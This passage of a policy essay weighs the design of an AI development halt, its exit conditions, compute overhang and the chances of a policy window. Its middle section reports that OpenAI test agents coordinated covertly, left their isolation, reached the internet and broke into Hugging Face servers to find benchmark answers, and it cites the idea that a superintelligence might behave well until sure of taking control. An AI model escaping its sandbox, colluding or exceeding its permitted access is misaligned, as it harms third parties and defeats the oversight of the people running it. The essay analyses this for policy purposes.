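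Power could also become concentrated in the regulator. If civilian agencies have no staff who can test models, Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect the intelligence agencies or the military to take over. They would probably work in secret, leaving companies and the public few ways to challenge their decisions. Companies might also share less information with a regulator that acts arbitrarily. A developer that found a dangerous biological capability in its next model might not report it to a government that had punished the last company to come forward.

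*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments build expertise, reporting channels and testing capacity now, before deciding what to restrict. It also recommends letting regulators update definitions faster than a legislature can amend a law. This makes outdated rules less likely, but it gives officials more discretion, as does the Sanders–Casar secretary's power to move the compute threshold. Any draft has to balance making rules easy to correct against the risk that officials will abuse their discretion. A draft might ease this conflict by letting the agency change technical definitions quickly, for example, while requiring Congress to approve any change that would bring many more companies or people under the law.

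### MIRI's rating of its own plan

Barnett and Scher use "lock-in" to mean a world stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, which is a larger problem than a bad statute. They give a halt a middling rating for this risk, the same as today's light regulation and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Only an American national project to win the AI race gets "High". By their estimate, a halt is no safer than present policy on lock-in, so the case for it rests on the other risks.

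Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their draft treaty, including the concentration of chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through shared control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

Their comparison assumes that somebody could soon build a superintelligence and make it obey. It is much weaker if that is decades away, because governments would hold the monitoring powers for all that time without having prevented any seizure of power.

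Supporters of a halt also want it to be somewhat durable. Barnett and Scher ask how a halt could survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. But the features that stop a new president from abandoning a good halt would also keep a bad one in place.

### Getting out of a halt

The objection that MIRI's draft has no exit plan comes from people who want AI development to continue under tight control. Scher and colleagues do suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions:

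- a research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend);
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

Nobody has to certify that these conditions have been met. One defender of the draft replies that its governing body could judge safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) once developers produced credible ones, and that any more specific plan written today would be guesswork.

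The critics also think the halt would slow the safety research needed to end it. Safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models and could use such models as assistants, and the draft restricts both the models and much of the research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AI systems able to do this research might be too weak to solve the hard problems or too untrustworthy to rely on. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. A treaty could partly meet the critics' objection by letting safety teams apply for more computing power for specific experiments, with outside experts checking the need.

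*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties for precedents, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke then compared possible conditions for raising a cap on training compute, four of which appear below.

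| Condition for relaxing the cap | How well it tracks the danger | How easily governments can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare bigger projects for the day after |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to prolong the halt, and old models reveal little about new ones |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required could refuse to join |
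| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about how much is enough |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for the next stage. If governments did not accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider caught up.

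The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft the halt continues, while under Finke's plan it ends unless they agree to extend it. People who think superintelligence would probably be fatal will prefer MIRI's default, and people who mainly fear a permanent restriction will prefer Finke's.

### Chips that pile up during a halt

If companies keep buying chips during a halt, a country that cheats can catch up faster with each passing month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that kept to the pause. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring.

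In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months. If both sides also carry out verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If the cost doubles, the pause is not worthwhile even at the start. Gan tests the model against Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a pause from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are far longer than any of these limits. The figures depend on payoffs Gan assumes, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate.

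The same equations show what could happen when a halt ends. In the scenario, an unrestricted company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Research speeds up as models improve and computing power grows, with four times the computing power doubling the speed. If the company pauses at the first milestone for n years, then restarts with the usual half of its chips on research, the same progress takes 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2ⁿ) months.

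| Length of the halt | Time to cover the same ground afterwards |
|---|---|
| No halt | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

After a five-year halt, a year and a half of dangerous progress would thus happen in a month, leaving little time to test one model before the next arrived. This is an extreme case because it assumes that chips keep accumulating at the present rate, and companies would probably buy fewer if they could use them only to run old models. MIRI's draft would also ban research into more efficient chips, though it would track chip production without capping it.

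A gradual restart would avoid the jump. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power on research instead of half. By the same arithmetic, a company that starts five years late would need only about 0.05 per cent. In one version, the company uses the delay for safety research, then follows the original schedule and puts its spare computing power into safety. This cuts the assumed risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

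The limits would have to bind rivals too, because a company that restarted slowly on its own would soon fall behind. A treaty therefore needs both a date and an agreed schedule for raising the cap. A more drastic solution is to scrap existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might then take a decade or more, but they chose to allow chips so that people could keep using today's models.

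### Sunsets, renewal votes, triggers and courts

Sunset clauses are the usual remedy for rule lock-in, but their record is mixed. The PATRIOT Act's clause removed few powers that agencies wanted to keep. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In Texas, state agencies are abolished on fixed dates unless the legislature renews them, and a permanent commission reviews each one first. Legislators have abolished about 40 agencies since 1977, after several hundred reviews. More often, the reviews changed how an agency worked, which suggests that a sunset works best when someone has the staff to examine the rule before it expires.

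Sunset clauses have been more effective at ending restrictions that had organised opponents. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Polls found that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, but it expired on 13 September 2004 because its opponents only had to prevent a vote to renew it.

A halt would be in the same position. AI companies would spend its last year lobbying against renewal and, as Finke warns, preparing to expand. In the US Senate, 41 opponents could usually block an extension. If the halt expired before safety research was finished, training would resume at full speed, with more chips than before.

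A draft could set different end dates for different powers. Powers over individuals, such as tracking researchers or secret inspections, could expire after a year or two unless legislators renewed them. The training cap could last longer, then rise in steps instead of ending all at once. Opponents would object that this keeps the most expensive restriction longest, but companies can see a training cap and fight it openly, whereas individuals may never learn that secret powers were abused.

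Renewal also has to depend on an actual vote. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency the president has declared, but Congress did not vote on ending one until 2019. Presidents extend emergencies by publishing a notice each year, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A president who could extend an AI halt this way could keep it in place almost indefinitely. A better rule would make the halt lapse or ease unless both chambers voted to renew it, and would guarantee that vote so that a few members could not block it.

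Staged triggers tie each restriction to an event, so that a minor incident brings only reporting duties and a model escaping its developer's control brings a halt. Each stage can also have its own condition for ending, but that condition can be too weak. The gain-of-function pause ended when officials adopted a review policy, whether or not the policy would catch dangerous experiments. The Sanders–Casar pause would likewise end when the new department had its staff and rules. A stricter condition would require the department to first test several existing models and find faults that outsiders had planted in them.

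Courts can correct an unlawful order, but their ruling may come too late to restore what the order stopped, as in the German case. A halt law could give companies a hearing within days and require a judge to rule within a month. Judges could then lift the order against a wrongly included company without ending the halt for everyone else. They would be less useful for deciding whether a type of model was dangerous. They also need to hear both sides, which the court that approved the phone-records programme did not do.

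### Whether preparation helps

A law written in a week probably will not contain all these limits, but one written in advance can. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that governments cannot invent standards and tests at the last minute, and that without them officials can only crack down or do nothing. Their argument supports preparing capacity more than preparing a halt. Winter and Bullock make a similar case, arguing that building capacity places almost no burden on companies, though it costs taxpayers money.

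However, a measure drafted in advance can still pass with little scrutiny. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act was already written when Congress attached it to a terrorism law without much debate about whether it belonged there. Legislators could likewise adopt a halt draft in a crisis without checking its old assumptions. They might copy MIRI's exception for running existing models after it had stopped being safe, a compute limit that had become far too loose, or a ban written for a danger that the incident did not involve.

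Preparation probably makes bad rules less likely to last if opponents have criticized the draft, the draft gives the date and reason for each assumption, and its measures are easy to undo. A draft that only its supporters have read could make the problem worse, because a polished text looks as though someone has already checked it. One safeguard would be a clause that suspends any number more than a year old until a named agency confirms or replaces it. The agency would have a deadline of a few days, so that the halt is not delayed.

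Even a well-tested draft can lose its safeguards before a vote. In October 2001, House leaders took a bill that every member of the Judiciary Committee supported and replaced it overnight. Advocates of a halt would need the support of the few people who control the final text, and those people would have to know which clauses limit the new powers and why those clauses should not be cut first.

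## Whether a usable window will open

A halt draft with all its safeguards intact is still useless without a policy window in which to pass it. Preparation would be wasted in any of four cases:

- The first serious AI incident is so destructive that nobody is left in a position to respond.
- Officials treat the incident as a security lapse or a product fault, and repair that.
- Public anger goes into other complaints about AI, such as electricity bills and lost jobs.
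- The window opens only after competitive lock-in has made stopping infeasible.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company without any human telling them to. MIRI's draft treaty had already been public for eight months, but by early December no government had adopted a binding halt.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Two weeks later one of them reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a July security problem on the same server did not know how much the agents were communicating. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July.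 Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck searched for the answers elsewhere, and from 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Most of them already had the right answer, but they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

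Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and two days later the company admitted that the agents were its own. OpenAI published a technical report with more details on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs and that the agents had entered other outside systems. One was a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

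OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The attack fits the definition of a warning shot, but it was mild. It hurt nobody, and OpenAI says it did not affect customer data.

### A letter, an accord and an election

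A week after OpenAI's admission, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

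OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. An early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws also asked the leading developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These lawmakers had just passed binding laws, so their letter was an admission that those laws could do little about the speed of development.

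On 29 September the White House published an executive order and an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies had signed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. It had not done so by 3 December, when officials and companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

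Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

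| Action in 2026 | Who decided | Binding? | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to two Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (June) | Federal officials | Yes, for a few weeks | None |
| OpenAI's delay of training runs (summer) | OpenAI | No | Some runs came later |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Employees | No | None |
| White House accord (September) | The president and six companies | No | None |
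| State frontier AI laws | State legislatures | Yes | None directly, since they require safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Restrictions on data centres (November) | Local voters | Yes, locally | May slow the growth of computing power |

Federal officials imposed binding restrictions on companies in 2026, but they acted before the Hugging Face attack and used powers they already had. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the two models to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages. After the attack, every step that affected training was voluntary. A company that delays its own training, or adopts a waiting period as Anthropic has, can resume whenever it likes.

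Voluntary steps can still spread. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun and that the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts recruits and customers until its rivals copy it. This probably works better for audits than for a halt, because employees and customers have more reason to reward a company for letting inspectors in than for stopping work on its next product.

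### Was the shock too small, or were drafts not the problem?

Supporters of preparation can argue that the July attack was too small to test their strategy. Nobody died, no service failed, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. An incident like the imagined week-long blackout would create far more pressure, and then the drafts would matter.

Sceptics can argue that a lack of drafts was never the obstacle. A complete treaty had been available since November 2025. By mid-September there were also three proposals in the Senate: Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, Josh Hawley's safety bill and a "kill switch" bill that John Kennedy was about to introduce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that no vote was scheduled on any of them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far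 from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to disagreement in Congress and Trump's opposition to regulation. Eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms had practically gone.

The sceptics have the better case on the treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing showed any interest in one. The domestic record is less clear. Sanders and Casar did not introduce their bill until late September, so Congress had no halt bill to vote on in late July, when the story was new. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) dates the change from vague statements to concrete legislative text to the autumn. A bill ready on 22 July might therefore have got further, though it would have faced the same president and the same Senate.

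Both sides can agree that there were not enough votes in 2026 and that the July attack did not change that. They disagree about whether a bigger shock would. One mild incident cannot settle the question. The sceptics would have much stronger evidence if a large shock happened when a draft was ready and still led to nothing.

The election may have done more than the attack to open a window. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected a strong frontier AI law within the first few months of 2027. He thought Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes and that Trump might sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, about 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* says Democrats are divided over licensing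 and liability, and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

By early December, three bills in circulation would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, although it is still a discussion draft. It was written without a catastrophe to prompt it. Under it, the Commerce Department's testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill passed. That would fill the gap in federal power to stop training, if the final text covers training as well as release.

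### An incident that nobody survives

A warning shot is useful only if it comes before the disaster. MIRI's clearest case against relying on one is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of its treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. It argues that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. The world lived with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's failure to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but if a single failure is fatal, nobody gets to learn from it. A system clever enough to take control might also behave well until it was sure of succeeding, so there would be no smaller incident of the same kind first.

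The agents of July 2026 behaved differently. They left messages where staff could have read them, crashed a server they depended on and interfered with one another. Several companies run systems like these, some more carefully than others, so it seems likely that other such systems will fail visibly before anyone builds a superintelligence.

OpenAI's slowness to notice them is less reassuring. The alert that exposed the agents came 68 days after the first note, and Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. A more capable system might do much more damage in that time. Better monitoring is clearly needed, but it would also stop most crude misbehaviour early. Politicians would then have fewer small accidents to react to, and the incidents that got through might be the serious ones.

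Some campaigners argue that governments don't need to see a disaster before they act, and correctly point out that governments grasped the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had detonated one. But the United States first responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, so fear of an unseen danger can start a race rather than stop one.

### An incident that officials treat as a security fault

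Early coverage of the July attack treated it mainly as a cybersecurity story. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented it as a sign of the security risks that capable models pose even during testing. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected questions about liability and disclosure. Much of OpenAI's response also concerned security, including stricter isolation of test systems and tighter control of internet access.

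This was a reasonable reading, since the agents did exploit flaws in real software while running with reduced safeguards. But it leads to patches and better test environments, and gives officials no reason to stop anyone from training a more capable model. In a similar case in December, the National Security Agency said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the government's advice to move to newer encryption standards. Here the security response was probably right, because a halt would not restore a cipher that somebody already knows how to weaken.

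However, some responses in July treated the incident as both a security problem and a misalignment problem. OpenAI itself described the agents' behaviour as misaligned, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of that side of the incident. House Democratic committee leaders have since asked five developers to report misalignment as well as safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Advocates had spent years explaining the term "misalignment", and officials now had a use for it. That work was a form of preparation, and it may have mattered more in 2026 than the treaty.

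Legislators who see an AI incident purely as hacking could still vote for a step toward a halt. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), some lawmakers want AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems after a breach. Such a measure would not restrict training, but the same equipment and staff would help to enforce an emergency stop.

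### Anger that goes elsewhere

Most Americans are worried about AI, and according to AP they overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping it under human control. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent named them as the most important issue, and a Gallup survey in which they ranked tenth out of eleven. These figures are compatible because a voter can have several major concerns but only one most important issue. The questions also combined AI with data centres, so the results don't show how many voters were concerned about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills.

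Candidates concentrated on more everyday concerns. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, utility costs linked to data centres and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues on which both parties campaigned. Congress was able to act on an AI grievance when it affected household budgets. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. None of the three September proposals on AI safety had come to a vote.

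Restrictions on data centres would be a poor substitute for a halt. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. But moratoriums would leave existing data centres running, and companies can build abroad, as Google is doing with a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A ban that voters passed because of noise or electricity prices would also lose its purpose once developers paid for quieter cooling and their own power stations.

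Other grievances can still help. Voters angry about electricity bills elected many of the legislators who will decide on the SAFE AI Act. Some campaigners think job losses could create the will to stop AI even without an accident. In November, an uproar over allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through a data centre company in Singapore led to bipartisan pressure for stricter export controls. The uproar had nothing to do with superintelligence, but if the stricter controls included tracking chips after sale, they would supply part of the verification system that MIRI needs.

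Advocates of a halt risk joining a coalition whose members want different things. A union, a parents' group and an AI safety organisation can all support "slowing AI down", but the union and the parents' group might leave if a company offered retraining money, age checks and cheaper electricity.

### A window that opens too late

Competitive lock-in was already strong in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the heads of the main companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could slow down alone without losing too much ground to its rivals.

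Financial interests add to the pressure against a halt. According to AP, Trump sees the AI industry as essential to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. The more a country's savings depend on AI companies, the more a halt would cost voters, even those who have never used a chatbot.

The spread of capable models could close the window. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities behind the July attack soon. A halt agreed among five or six companies would have covered nearly everyone at the frontier in 2026, but a few years later it might cover only a fraction of the developers of dangerous models. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its provisions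 would take effect in September 2028, two months after that period ends.

Yet rivals took steps toward restraint and cooperation during 2026. Employees of competing laboratories signed the same text, OpenAI delayed its own runs, and Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. A small shock was enough to prompt these steps. If lock-in were complete, OpenAI would presumably have kept training at full speed. But the steps required little sacrifice, and none obliged a company to give up its lead. A step that required more, such as several companies accepting outside checks on a shared delay, would be better evidence that lock-in is incomplete.

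### A simple model

The four cases can go into a rough calculation of whether preparing is worth the effort. Let a sound halt be worth 1, and let p be the chance that a usable window opens. Let g be the amount by which preparation raises the chance of a sound halt once the window is open, and h the expected harm from a bad halt that preparation makes more likely. Then:

value of preparing = p × g − h

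Advocates could instead spend the same effort pressing for ordinary binding rules now, such as mandatory testing, which would have some value n. Preparing is the better use of effort if p is greater than the break-even point, (n + h) ÷ g.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a serious incident is certain to happen. There is an 80 per cent chance that people survive it in a position to respond, and a 50 per cent chance that officials then see it as a reason to limit frontier development. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that public anger stays focused on AI and a 50 per cent chance that lock-in is not yet complete. Multiplying the four gives a p of 10 per cent.

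Suppose preparation raises the chance of a sound halt in such a window from 10 to 30 per cent, so g is 0.2. Suppose it also adds a 2 per cent chance of a bad halt that does a quarter as much harm as a sound one does good, so h is 0.005. This harm does not depend on p, because politicians can misuse a draft in a crisis that doesn't suit it. With p at 0.1, the value of preparing is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.005, or 0.015.

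Suppose the same effort, spent pressing for rules now, would raise the chance of binding rules this year by 3 percentage points, and that those rules are worth a quarter of a sound halt. Then n is 0.0075, half the value of preparing, and the break-even p is about 6 per cent. But if the election has made Congress easier to influence, the same effort might raise the chance of binding rules by 10 points. Then n is 0.025, the break-even p rises to 15 per cent, and pressing for rules now is the better choice.

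| Gain from preparation once a window opens (g) | Break-even p if pressing now adds 3 points | Break-even p if pressing now adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63% | Preparation never wins |
| 10 points | 13% | 30% |
| 20 points | 6% | 15% |
| 40 points | 3% | 8% |

The top row corresponds to the sceptics' view of 2026. If a lack of drafts was not the obstacle, g is tiny, and even a likely window would hardly justify writing more drafts. The disagreement over the July attack is therefore largely about g, and better evidence about g would change the result more than settling whether p is 10 or 12 per cent.

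The four chances also affect each other. Suppose a mild incident is 99 per cent survivable but has a 20 per cent chance of convincing officials, while a terrible one is 40 per cent survivable and has an 80 per cent chance. The terrible incident is then more likely to be both survivable and convincing, at 32 per cent against 20 per cent. It would be perverse to prefer it for that reason, since it leaves a 60 per cent chance that nobody can respond, and the model counts only the value of a halt, not the damage done by the incident. For anyone who thinks a halt would itself be harmful, its value is negative, and preparing for one is a net loss at every p.

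The model also assumes that all the effort goes to one use or the other, although the first hours spent on a draft probably achieve more than the last. Suppose a fifth of the effort, spent on drafting, gives 12 of the 20 points of gain and carries the full risk of harm. That drafting would be worth 0.1 × 0.12 − 0.005, or 0.007. Spending the other four fifths on pressing for rules after the election would add 0.02, for a total of 0.027, slightly more than either use alone.

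### Acting now or waiting

Ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Chesterman and Hall (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist who had both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI, made their case in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. If governments leave serious institution-building until the first AI crisis, they write, "we will already have failed." They want governments to start building an international AI agency at once. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that lack expertise. They would begin with a coalition of willing states so that neither the US nor China could delay the start.

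They do not propose a halt, and their agency would not license every model. It would be the kind of institution that made it easier to respond to Chernobyl, but without the United States and China it could not inspect most of the leading developers. They also see public concern as a resource that can fade. The midterms give this view some support, since the summer's concern helped candidates win seats in Congress only because an election happened to follow within four months.

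MIRI's objection is different. Its annotated treaty advises governments against settling for steps that merely keep a halt possible. The drafters think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. This seems at odds with Barnett and Scher's main request, to preserve the option to halt. To address the difference, the annotated treaty adds that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps.

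Soares also thought the July letter played down the danger by saying that society "may need" to buy time, when experts disagree about whether AI has a modest or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi agreed that the letter was soft but thought a stronger one would have attracted fewer and less senior signers. Many signers supported building the capacity to slow down but not using it yet. In 2026, a request for preparation won broader support inside the companies than any call for a halt had.

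The usual reply to MIRI and to Chesterman and Hall is that people can press for rules now and also prepare for a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI called it simply prudent to build the trust and infrastructure for a slowdown at short notice. A campaign group called Irreplaceable, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, began spending a seven-figure sum in December on a call to halt all frontier development. According to AP, its director thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Congress would then halt development first and write the law during the pause, the reverse of the usual order.

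Doing both is hard for a small organisation, since the same few people draft texts, meet legislators and talk to journalists. Counting on a crisis can also weaken action now. An official who opposes regulation can say that an emergency plan exists and nothing more is needed. Donors may save their money until a crisis comes. Advocates who expect voters to respond only to a disaster may stop trying to persuade them, though the polls suggest that most voters already want AI to slow down.

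It is hard to find anyone in 2026 who held back for these reasons. Amodei signed a letter asking for tools in July and proposed binding rules in November, some of which Anthropic had already adopted. Before the July attack, thezvi opposed a forced slowdown as premature but supported preparation. In both cases, preparation went together with growing demands. But this evidence is weak, because people who quietly do less because they expect a crisis leave no record. As a safeguard, an organisation could set a date by which it will ask legislators to introduce a draft it has kept in reserve, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

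### What preparation is worth without a window

If p is zero, the formula reduces to −h, so preparation is worthwhile only if it has other benefits, as some of it could. Legislators can copy a definition of training compute, a rule protecting safety repairs or a procedure for emergency orders into an ordinary bill. Incident reports and a chip register would still have their other uses. The accord's audits, if companies carry them out, would give outside experts practice in examining frontier models, which a future inspectorate would need.

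Other parts, such as the guarded buildings for privately owned chips and the controls on research, would be worth almost nothing if no crisis came. Describing them takes little work, since a handful of researchers produced MIRI's whole draft, but putting them into practice would be expensive. An advocate with limited money could therefore ask whether each item would be worth funding if a crisis were certain not to happen. Items that pass can go ahead at once. The rest should stay as drafts, which are easy to keep up to date.
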